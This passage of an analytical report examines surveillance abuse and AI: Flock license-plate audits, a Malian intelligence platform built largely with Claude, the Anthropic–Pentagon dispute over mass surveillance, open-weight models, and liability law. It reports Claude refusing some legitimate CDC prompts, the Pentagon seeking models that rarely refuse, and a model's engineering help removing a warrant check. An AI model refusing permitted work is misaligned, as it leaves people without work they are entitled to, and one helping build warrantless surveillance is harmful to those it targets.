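Flock logs every search. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, argues that the prosecutions show the safeguards work, because investigators used the logs to prove misuse. But someone first needs a reason to check the logs. The Institute for Justice reviewed dozens of stalking cases and found that most surfaced because a victim complained, while internal investigations first uncovered only a few.

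Publishing the logs helped outsiders find some of the other cases. In Milwaukee, people an officer had searched for nearly 180 times found out from Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects logs released by local governments. In at least five other cases on the institute's list, a reporter prompted the investigation by asking a question or studying public logs. Many departments don't release their logs, so residents of those areas can't check this way.

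Requiring officers to enter a reason for each search exposed very little misuse. In Norfolk, Virginia, officers entered "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of the 230,000 searches recorded over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" and nobody noticed. In Wisconsin, an officer accused of checking whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic had labelled his searches "welfare" checks.

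Norfolk's total is about 315 searches a day. A supervisor who spent two minutes checking each one would need more than ten hours a day. Software could instead count how often each officer searched for each plate. This would probably have exposed an officer in Lufkin, Texas, well before he reached the 10,000 or more searches he allegedly made for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew.

In April 2026 Flock introduced an optional feature of this kind, Audit Assistance, which looks for patterns such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of activity in the middle of the night. Savannah fired six police employees after the software flagged possible misuse, according to Croft. Kantra (2026) reports that the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited the feature with exposing three deputies.

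Automated review seems to find officers whom supervisors had missed, but it can find them late. Two of the officers Savannah fired had allegedly made about 400 searches each. Automated review is also likely to miss someone who searches once a month to see whether an ex has moved. Flock won't disclose what triggers an alert because it thinks officers would use the details to avoid detection. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project wants evidence that Flock's feature works before any department relies on it in place of human audits.

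### What Flock changed

On 13 August, about a week after the *Post* investigation, Flock announced that it would make several optional safeguards mandatory. *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) describes the changes.

| Safeguard | Before the changes | Flock's plan | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case code for each search | Optional since July 2025 | Required by the end of 2026, except in emergencies | An officer enters the code of an unrelated case |
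| Audit Assistance | Optional, used by about a third of agencies | Required by the end of 2026 | The reviewer is the stalker, or too busy to look |
| Automatic lockout | None | Suspends a flagged user until an administrator reviews the searches | An officer searches too rarely to trigger it |
| How long Flock keeps plate records | 30 days by default | Seven days by default | Existing customers keep their current period |

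Fortune (2026) also reports that the system would lock out flagged users pending an internal review. But The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026) reports that the company was still considering the lockout.

A lockout could help victims most, because it would take effect while the stalking was going on. But in some towns the administrator who would review the searches is the police chief, and chiefs are among those accused. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the chief and his deputy resigned over allegations that they had tracked the chief's ex-wife. A lockout there would need a reviewer outside the department.

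Deleting records sooner would help someone whose ex wants to know where she was last month. It would help Bakely much less, since her former boyfriend sometimes searched for her dozens of times in a week. Flock also lets officers put a car on a "hot list" and get an alert whenever a camera detects it, so they don't need old records to follow someone. Institute for Justice (2026) dismisses the changes as "window dressing", partly because departments still choose how long to keep records and often lack the staff for audits.

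Langley has defended the misuse of Flock as a trade-off for the million or more criminal investigations it supports each year. That may justify keeping the network, but it doesn't explain why the safeguards were optional, since typing a case number takes a detective a few seconds. Langley told the *Post* he had hoped local lawmakers would make the safeguards compulsory, and decided to act because they hadn't.

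Departments can also give fewer people access. Milwaukee removed access for most of its officers after its stalking case. Detectives who keep their logins can still run searches for colleagues, but supervisors have fewer accounts to check, and an officer without a login who wants to track an ex has to involve someone else. In Hall County, Georgia, two deputies resigned after one ran searches for the other, who had no access.

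### Mali's platform after the ban

Flock can suspend an officer's access because it controls the servers that hold the license plate records. Anthropic had no such control over Lakana 360, a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, once a customer had built it with Claude's help. Anthropic believes the customer was an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, and describes Claude as the project's main engineering workforce.

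The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks, roughly one for every person in the country. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or VPNs, and infer secret meetings. It also matches people against the national biometric registry. An intelligence officer can enter any phone number and get a dossier written by a language model.

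Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, and the consultant designed the platform to get around that requirement. The part that writes dossiers originally checked for a warrant, but at the operator's request it skips that check by default. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, so a dossier could put someone in serious danger.

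Vetting customers at sign-up would probably not have stopped the project. With one subscription, the consultant would have looked like the many programmers who work alone for clients they never mention to an AI company. The requests were more revealing, because removing a warrant check from a system that intercepts a whole country's calls should be easier to recognise as abuse than most surveillance coding. Refusing that request could have slowed the work, though the consultant might have removed the check by hand.

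Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the consultant from using Claude to design and write software. The ban didn't affect the platform, because Mali's intelligence service had installed it on its own premises with a local model to write the dossiers. The service will still need engineers when the phone networks change or the software breaks, so losing Claude may make the system more expensive to maintain. But those engineers can use another company's model or an open-weight one.

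### What nobody can take back

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can withdraw the official download, but anyone who already has the files can keep using and sharing them. Users can also remove much of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests with a modest amount of extra training. Releasing a later version with better safeguards doesn't stop people from misusing the old one.

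Open-weight models are now only slightly behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. A consultant who loses access to Claude can therefore switch to a model about as good as the best ones available earlier in the year.

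That delay matters most for work that only the newest models can do, such as engineering a complicated system with little human help. It matters much less for writing a dossier from call records, which older models can do well enough, or for deanonymization, which open-weight models did well in Wen and Li's test.

Some uses of a model can still be controlled after its weights are published. The largest open models need several expensive data-centre chips, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can limit requests and close accounts. A stalker with a laptop would have to use such a service or settle for a smaller model. The smaller model could still summarise an ex-partner's posts in private, and a government can afford to run the larger ones itself.

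A local model also doesn't come with Flock's license plate records or Clearview's photographs, so a stalker who downloads a model still depends on companies that can refuse access to that data. Mali's intelligence service doesn't face that obstacle because it takes its data directly from the country's phone networks.

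## Governments as customers

Anthropic could ban the consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform because the work broke its rules. A government can also buy a model openly and use it for surveillance that its own law allows. Abuse detection can flag that use only if the contract forbids it. The best-documented dispute over such a contract is between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

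### The terms before the dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out much of the history. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI signed deals with the same ceiling that month.

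Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser rules than its commercial customers. These rules allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't treat these two bans as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

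The first public friction came in September 2025, when Semafor reported that Anthropic had annoyed the White House by refusing to allow some law-enforcement surveillance with its models. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, surveillance and the next frontier of AI privacy* (2025), Emre Kazim, who runs an AI governance company, defended the refusal. He argued that police are supposed to have grounds before they investigate someone, and that using a model to search everyone's records for people who fit a profile treats the whole population as suspects. But he also thought lawmakers should have made the choice instead of Anthropic.

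### What each side wanted

That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

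Anthropic's Dario Amodei explained the surveillance ban in emails to the Pentagon's Emil Michael. He argued that the law hadn't caught up with AI and raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On 26 February, Amodei (2026) made the refusal public in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work and accepted that the Pentagon, not companies, makes military decisions. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

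Amodei's argument is strongest where a law's protections depended on surveillance being laborious. If suppliers provide whatever is lawful, new kinds of monitoring may become routine before Congress debates them. But a company can't easily tell whether legislators overlooked a gap in the law or chose to leave it. For example, when the Senate stopped the 2024 bill against government purchases of data, some legislators knew the law allowed those purchases and chose not to change it.

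The Pentagon's main argument was about who gives the orders. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said its competitors would never hold a veto over his department. AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration that filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may turn down government business but objects to one becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who abuses surveillance powers but cannot choose who runs Anthropic.

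Another objection was practical. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either ban. No military could accept that in the middle of an attack. The objection is much weaker for domestic surveillance, because an agency that wants to search a year of location records can usually wait for an answer.

The Pentagon could have preserved both principles by buying a different model. Anthropic would have stayed out of surveillance, and officials would have kept control of their operations.

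### The government's measures

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon keep it out of sensitive systems. He also suggested he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are inconsistent, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

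After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military work. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

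### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a fair chance to respond first. The 2010 law before her concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do that. Her ruling ended the ban on contractors dealing with the company but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

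Challenges under the other law, from 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the risk of courts managing military technology during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

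According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever that person's motive. Anthropic can't switch off a model it has delivered, but it trains the new versions the Pentagon needs. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The majority also disagreed with Lin about motive, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

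Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, pointed out that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate deception, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. Her reading seems better suited to a dispute over surveillance, because the Pentagon knew about the surveillance ban from the start and could plan around it, whereas a hidden fault can surprise a commander.

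On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. In the meantime, the Pentagon may exclude Claude under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban.

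Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government are less hostile than the lawsuits suggest. Lin's order cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's new model at the time. Boguslaw reports that Anthropic has since been hiring national-security sales staff to try to restart its military contracts.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

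OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, the day after Anthropic's deadline. The contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the kind of clause Anthropic had rejected. But in a statement republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

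The first version of the surveillance clause protected Americans' "private information", which did not stop the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the wording left legitimate questions about legal forms of surveillance, and said the public shouldn't have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies (both quoted in TechRadar). OpenAI's Sam Altman admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

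On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger wording to their agreement. The new wording, published in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through commercially purchased personal data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using the company's services.

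Within days of punishing Anthropic, the Pentagon agreed to a written limit on domestic surveillance with one of Anthropic's rivals. The limit is softer than Anthropic's because it applies "consistent with applicable laws" and covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance. EFF warns that agencies often get around privacy protections by relying on data they bought or collected incidentally, while looking for something else. The new wording covers purchased data but is unclear about incidental collection, as Tech Policy Press also points out.

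Much less is public about the terms for Google and xAI. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the concerns it had, and his January order applied to all AI contracts, so Google and xAI have probably accepted "any lawful use". The Intercept sued for the contracts and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. By September the government had released only OpenAI's contract for classified networks, according to Biddle. Without the others, it is hard to tell whether Google or xAI obtained anything like OpenAI's clause on purchased data.

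### One database under four contracts

Suppose a military intelligence unit buys a year of location records for a million phones in the United States. An analyst asks a model which phones were at three protests against a new base, and where each of those phones is overnight. The overnight addresses would identify most of the protesters.

| Contract term | May the model answer? | What remains open |
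|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Yes, unless a law or court forbids it | Whether anyone outside the department will test its view of the law |
| OpenAI's first clause, on "private information" | Probably | Whether data on open sale counts as private |
| OpenAI's amended clause | Probably not, because this is deliberate tracking | What counts as deliberate, and how the opening words about applicable law limit the ban |
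| Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans | No, if this counts as mass surveillance | How many people make surveillance "mass" |

Now suppose the unit is looking for ten foreign agents in the same records. The model has to examine the movements of all one million phones to rule out 999,990 of them. Under OpenAI's amended clause, the Pentagon could say it was deliberately tracking only ten people. But if the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, analysts will have about 1,000 innocent people to investigate, most of them probably American. The difference between deliberate and incidental monitoring mattered less when nobody had time to follow up every match.

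An "any lawful use" clause has the advantage of changing with the law. If Congress banned these purchases tomorrow, the analyst's request would be prohibited under every such contract without renegotiation. The clause would just as automatically allow more if Congress or a court widened the government's powers. The agency's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, and the people it searched can rarely challenge them.

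A contract that explicitly bans mass surveillance protects people even when the law doesn't, but it needs to define the term carefully. Searching a million people's movements for protesters surely counts and searching for one suspect's phone doesn't, but a search for 500 listed members of a campaign group falls in between. If the contract doesn't settle such cases, whoever runs the system will in practice decide them.

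### What a developer can see

Some customers buy a service with no retention, where the developer processes each request but doesn't keep it. An automatic filter can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators have no record of earlier activity to review.

The developer sees even less in a closed deployment, where it hands over the model and the customer or a contractor runs it on a classified network or in its own building. Lin's order describes how this works for Claude Gov. The system gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the scoring can't block anything. Anthropic also can't read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivery. Lin calls Anthropic's usage restrictions "a purely contractual limit".

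If an analyst had asked Claude Gov to find the protesters, Anthropic would have had no way of noticing. OpenAI similarly criticised rivals for relying mainly on usage policies in national-security work, and said its own approach gave better protection. But a supplier that can't see the work can't check compliance with a contract clause any more easily than with a usage policy, and Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't control how the Pentagon uses its models in operations.

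The same lack of visibility helped Anthropic in court. Michael had justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle or leave a back door in it. Anthropic showed that it lacked the access to do either, and the government then argued instead that a future version might be sabotaged.

A supplier may still hear of a breach from a contractor, a journalist or a whistleblower, but following up can be risky. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked the contractor Palantir about Claude's role. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's software would keep working, according to Bot Mutiny. Other suppliers may now hesitate to ask how a customer used their models.

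Refusal training is the one technical control that stays with the model inside a closed network. A developer could train a model to refuse to track large numbers of Americans, and this would work without anyone monitoring its use. It would also stop some legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

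The Pentagon tests each new model before approving it and can reject one that refuses too much. A companion article to Biddle's reports that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for AI designed to rarely refuse requests. The appeals court treated Anthropic's power to shape Claude through training as part of the security risk. So a developer can enforce a surveillance ban through refusals only if its government customer accepts the refusals as well as the ban, or has no better model to buy.

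The most realistic check would probably come from inside the government. An inspector general, who audits a department from within, could have staff with security clearances review a sample of the highest-scoring prompts and report to Congress. Claude Gov already produces the scores. The supplier would not need to see classified work, but the department would have to cooperate, or Congress would have to require it.

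### Data platforms and legal orders

A data platform knows more about what a government gets from it, at least when it supplies the data itself. It can also refuse to supply a monitoring company without deciding whether the police may lawfully use the product, as Twitter did when it cut off Geofeedia. It can't, however, refuse a valid legal order. If investigators bring a warrant for one user's private messages, the platform has to hand over the messages or challenge the warrant in court.

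A platform can make mass surveillance harder by refusing to supply government agencies with a commercial feed of everyone's posts. An agency without the feed can still demand data from particular accounts, but it has to name them, and the platform has a record of what it disclosed. US investigators generally also have to persuade a judge before they can get private messages. They can get some other records, such as the name on an account, with a subpoena that no judge has approved, but requesting 1,000 people's records this way takes far more work than searching for them in a feed.

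If a developer refuses to supply an agency with its model, the agency can give the same data to another model without going to a judge. Requiring a legal order for data held by platforms offers protection only if courts sometimes refuse to issue one, and agencies can avoid the large platforms altogether by buying from data brokers.

### When a rival will take the contract

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the work on Maven, a military data system built by Palantir, had moved months earlier. In June, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace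 Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Replacing Claude therefore took about seven months. If the Pentagon had wanted a model for domestic surveillance, Anthropic's refusal would have delayed it by that long at most, and probably less. The refusal may not have prevented any surveillance, since the Pentagon says its own guidelines already forbid the mass surveillance of Americans. Michael also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model. With several suppliers, the department will be able to work around the next refusal more easily. Unit 8200 similarly moved its recordings when Microsoft cut it off.

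Anthropic's refusal probably had more effect on OpenAI's contract than on the Pentagon's abilities. The dispute made people read OpenAI's terms closely, and within days the company had amended them to cover purchased data. It might have done so anyway, but few people would have noticed the words "private information" in an ordinary procurement deal. The amended clause covers models that the Pentagon is using, while Anthropic's stricter ban now covers almost none of the Pentagon's classified work.

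Suppliers could achieve more if several of them refused the same use. OpenAI has said that other leading developers generally share its red lines. If all of them held to a ban on domestic mass surveillance, an agency would have to use an open-weight model instead, which might be good enough for searching location records.

The penalties make such a common front unlikely. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. A supplier that considers refusing now risks losing perhaps ten times what the contract would pay. Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and risking the same label.

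A developer has more bargaining power when no rival can match its product. That may be why parts of the government kept working with Anthropic on Mythos while the Pentagon was removing Claude. But competitors tend to catch up within months, and a government that wants a model for surveillance can wait until they do.

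## What the law requires of platforms and developers

When a developer turns down surveillance work, a rival can take the contract, but a law can bind them all. Lawmakers still have to choose which companies to bind, because a surveillance file on an exile may involve the forum that hosted her posts, a company that copied them and the developer whose model summarised them.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

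The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. That party then has a reason to take precautions, and society spends as little as possible on preventing harm.

American courts sometimes use a related formula, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, to decide whether a party was negligent. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, the court should compare B with the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. The burden includes drawbacks for innocent users, such as newcomers who can't read a forum because of its login wall.

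The table applies Calabresi's test to two hypothetical problems, each causing $10 million of harm a year. In one, monitoring companies copy a forum's profiles in bulk and sort them with whatever model is available. In the other, stalkers read a few posts and then ask a chatbot where the author lives.

| Problem | Precaution | Yearly burden | Harm prevented | Burden per dollar of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
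| Bulk copying | Forum checks new accounts and blocks scrapers | $2 million | $5 million | $0.40 |
| Bulk copying | Developer reviews customers who sort posts | $3 million | $1 million | $3.00 |
| Home addresses | Forum hides all profiles from strangers | $6 million | $1 million | $6.00 |
| Home addresses | Developer trains its model to withhold them | $1 million | $4 million | $0.25 |

The forum can prevent bulk copying at lower cost, because a copier can replace a model more easily than the posts. The developer's reviews would have to prevent $7.5 million of the harm to do as well. The developer is better placed to protect home addresses, because refusing a single question can work and the address probably comes from a data broker, not the forum.

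With different numbers, both companies' precautions could be worthwhile, and putting the whole duty on one company would then mean losing some cheap protection. Judges would also depend on the companies for most of the cost figures.

Stalkers could prevent the harm most easily, by leaving their victims alone. Victims seek compensation from companies partly because a stalker may have no money or may be impossible to identify.

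### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban applies only to "untargeted" collection, so police can still collect pictures of one suspect. It also applies only to faces, so it does not cover a system that identifies people from their forum posts, like the one Lermen and colleagues built.

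For most other surveillance tools, the Act divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it professionally. A stalker who uses a tool for private purposes isn't a deployer, so the Act imposes no duties on them.

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many face-search tools for police. The provider has to assess the risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The deployer has to follow the instructions, assign trained people to supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Police who use face recognition on recorded footage to find a suspect will generally need approval from a judge or a similar authority.

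These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the delay also covers law enforcement and border management, and is meant to leave time for technical standards.

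The EU postponed some rules, but its AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, still got its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, ComplexDiscovery reports. The duties it enforces mostly concern documentation, copyright and the most severe risks, and none specifically requires a developer to look for stalkers.

Someone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to a regulator but can't claim compensation under the Act. A victim seeking compensation has to use other laws, starting with data protection law.

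### What platforms and scrapers owe the people they hold data on

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a data platform to build privacy into its service and its default settings. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €265 million in November 2022 because scrapers had misused Facebook's contact-search tools and data on about 533 million users had ended up online. The platform was liable even though outsiders copied the data, as it should be for bulk collection under the cheapest-preventer test.

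Users can also claim compensation. In a case about the same leak, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that merely losing control of personal data counts as harm, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. If all of the roughly six million affected German users claimed that much, Meta would owe about €600 million. Few people will sue for €100 on their own, so the threat to the company depends on lawyers bringing many claims together.

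Under the GDPR, a person or company that scrapes personal data has its own duties from the moment it copies the data, even if the posts were public. It needs a legal basis, usually has to tell people within a month that it holds their data, and has to answer requests to see or delete it. Stricter rules apply to biometric data used to identify someone. But the GDPR exempts purely personal activity, so a stalker might argue that it doesn't cover notes kept at home.

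Victims may also be able to demand changes to a model. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) describes a claim by the MP Jess Asato under Britain's version of these rules. She wants a court to make xAI delete the sexualized images of her and permanently prevent Grok from generating more. If she succeeds, someone whose address a chatbot keeps revealing could ask for a similar order.

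### Clearview's unpaid fines

These duties achieve little against a company that ignores them, such as Clearview AI. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview roughly €100 million in total for collecting images of Europeans' faces, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb. Clearview didn't contest those decisions, but CyberInsider reports that it neither paid the fines nor stopped processing European data. It argues that it has no place of business in the EU and that the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

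Clearview appealed only in Britain, against a fine of £7.5 million. An appeal tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the regulator had authority over the company, but the ruling didn't settle whether Clearview must pay.

In the same month, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some privacy violations are crimes. Clearview's executives could face personal liability and even jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The complaint might work where fines haven't, because an executive may want to travel to Europe even if the company has no assets there. But prosecutors first have to take up the case.

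Americans have got more from Clearview than Europeans have. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gives people in its database a 23% stake, then valued at about $52 million, because the company couldn't afford a large cash payment. Those people now profit if Clearview does well, so the settlement seems poorly suited to deterring it.

### Biometric and privacy laws in the states

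Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act created most of the pressure for that settlement. The Act requires companies to disclose that they are collecting biometric data, get written consent and publish rules for deleting the data, as Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026) explains. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation, or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving that anyone stalked them.

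That case concerns recordings by Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and involves more than 13 million Apple IDs. In June a federal judge also certified three classes of iPhone users over face recognition in Apple's Photos app, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026). Class actions make small claims worth bringing. At $1,000 per ID, the Siri case would in theory be worth $13 billion.

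Text has much weaker protection. About 20 states have general privacy laws, but these typically exempt information that people have made public, and most leave enforcement to the state's attorney general. California makes it easier for residents to have their home addresses deleted. Since August 2026, data brokers there have had to process deletion requests that residents submit through a single state website, which may protect them from a stalker better than suing a broker afterwards.

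### What Section 230 shields

The main US legal protection for data platforms is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996. According to the legal news site Mondaq, to use this protection a company has to show that it runs an online service, that the claim treats it as the publisher of information, and that someone else provided that information. If a stalker posts a woman's address on a forum, she can sue the stalker but generally not the forum.

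Claims about a product's design sometimes overcome this defence. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents whose sons had died in a car crash sue Snap over a filter that displayed users' speed. Their claim concerned Snap's own feature, not anything a user had posted. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says claims based on safety features or a duty of care have sometimes succeeded in the same way.

Matthew Herrick had similarly argued that the design of the dating app Grindr made it too hard to exclude an abuser. His ex-boyfriend had impersonated him on the app and sent hundreds of men to his home and workplace. But an appeals court ruled in 2019 that Section 230 barred the claim because the harm came from what the ex-boyfriend posted.

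Courts have since become more receptive to design claims. The highest court in Massachusetts let the state sue over Instagram's design, in an opinion reproduced in Meta's *Appendix to Extension Application* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* reports that a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective, addictive products. If a surveillance company scraped a user's posts from a forum with no rate limits, the user could try the same argument against the forum. She would still have to prove how the copying harmed her, which is much harder than proving an injury from a car crash.

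Companies that write their own content about people are more exposed to liability. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling against LiveRamp, which allegedly sold profiles of people to other companies. The court held that Section 230 didn't protect LiveRamp because it had helped create the profiles. A chatbot that turns 500 posts into a profile contributes at least as much to the content as LiveRamp did.

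No court has settled whether Section 230 covers chatbots. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) finds that judges have protected the use of generative AI to moderate posts but questioned its use to rewrite advertisements. Tran's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* (2026) explains that AI companies want courts to treat a model's output as speech, which the First Amendment protects, and also to grant them Section 230 immunity. They avoid testing the question because a judge who decided that the output wasn't speech could remove both protections.

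US law puts little pressure on the data platform, even though the platform can often prevent bulk collection at the lowest cost. The main exception is when a platform breaks a promise to its users. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion, partly for misleading users about how much of their data third-party apps could access.

### The AirTag lawsuits

Section 230 does not prevent people from suing the maker of a tracking device. Lauren Hughes, whose ex-boyfriend allegedly used an AirTag to find her, sued Apple in 2022, and 37 others later joined her, according to Law&Crime.

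In *Hughes v. Apple, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed most of the claims but let three plaintiffs proceed with claims of negligence and design defect. Under California law, a design can be defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was practical, a test close to Hand's formula. Chhabria later dismissed product-liability claims by people outside California because the law of the place where the harm happened takes precedence (Law360, *Hughes et al v. Apple, Inc*).

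The plaintiffs have useful evidence. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026) reports that Apple received more than 40,000 stalking reports in three years. Apple acknowledged in internal documents that its safeguards would "deter as opposed to prevent malicious use". AirTags initially took 72 hours to alert a victim. Apple later shortened the delay, which suggests that a safer design was practical from the start.

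But in March 2026 Chhabria refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, because state laws and the circumstances of each stalking differ. Atkins (2026), in *Apple AirTag Plaintiffs Can't Get Class Cert. In Tracking Suit*, notes that Chhabria had compared the case with lawsuits against Uber over assaults by drivers. More than 30 people have since filed their own suits. The iPhone users in the Photos case, whose phones grouped photos by face, can sue together because Apple's software treated them all alike. They may therefore find it easier to get a lawyer than people who were stalked with AirTags.

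### The FTC and stalkerware makers

The FTC can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices without waiting for a victim to sue. In 2019 it brought its first case against a maker of stalking apps, Retina-X. Buyers had to bypass some of the phone's security to install the apps, and the company did nothing to check that they had a lawful purpose. The settlement barred Retina-X from selling monitoring apps unless it took steps to ensure that customers used them legitimately.

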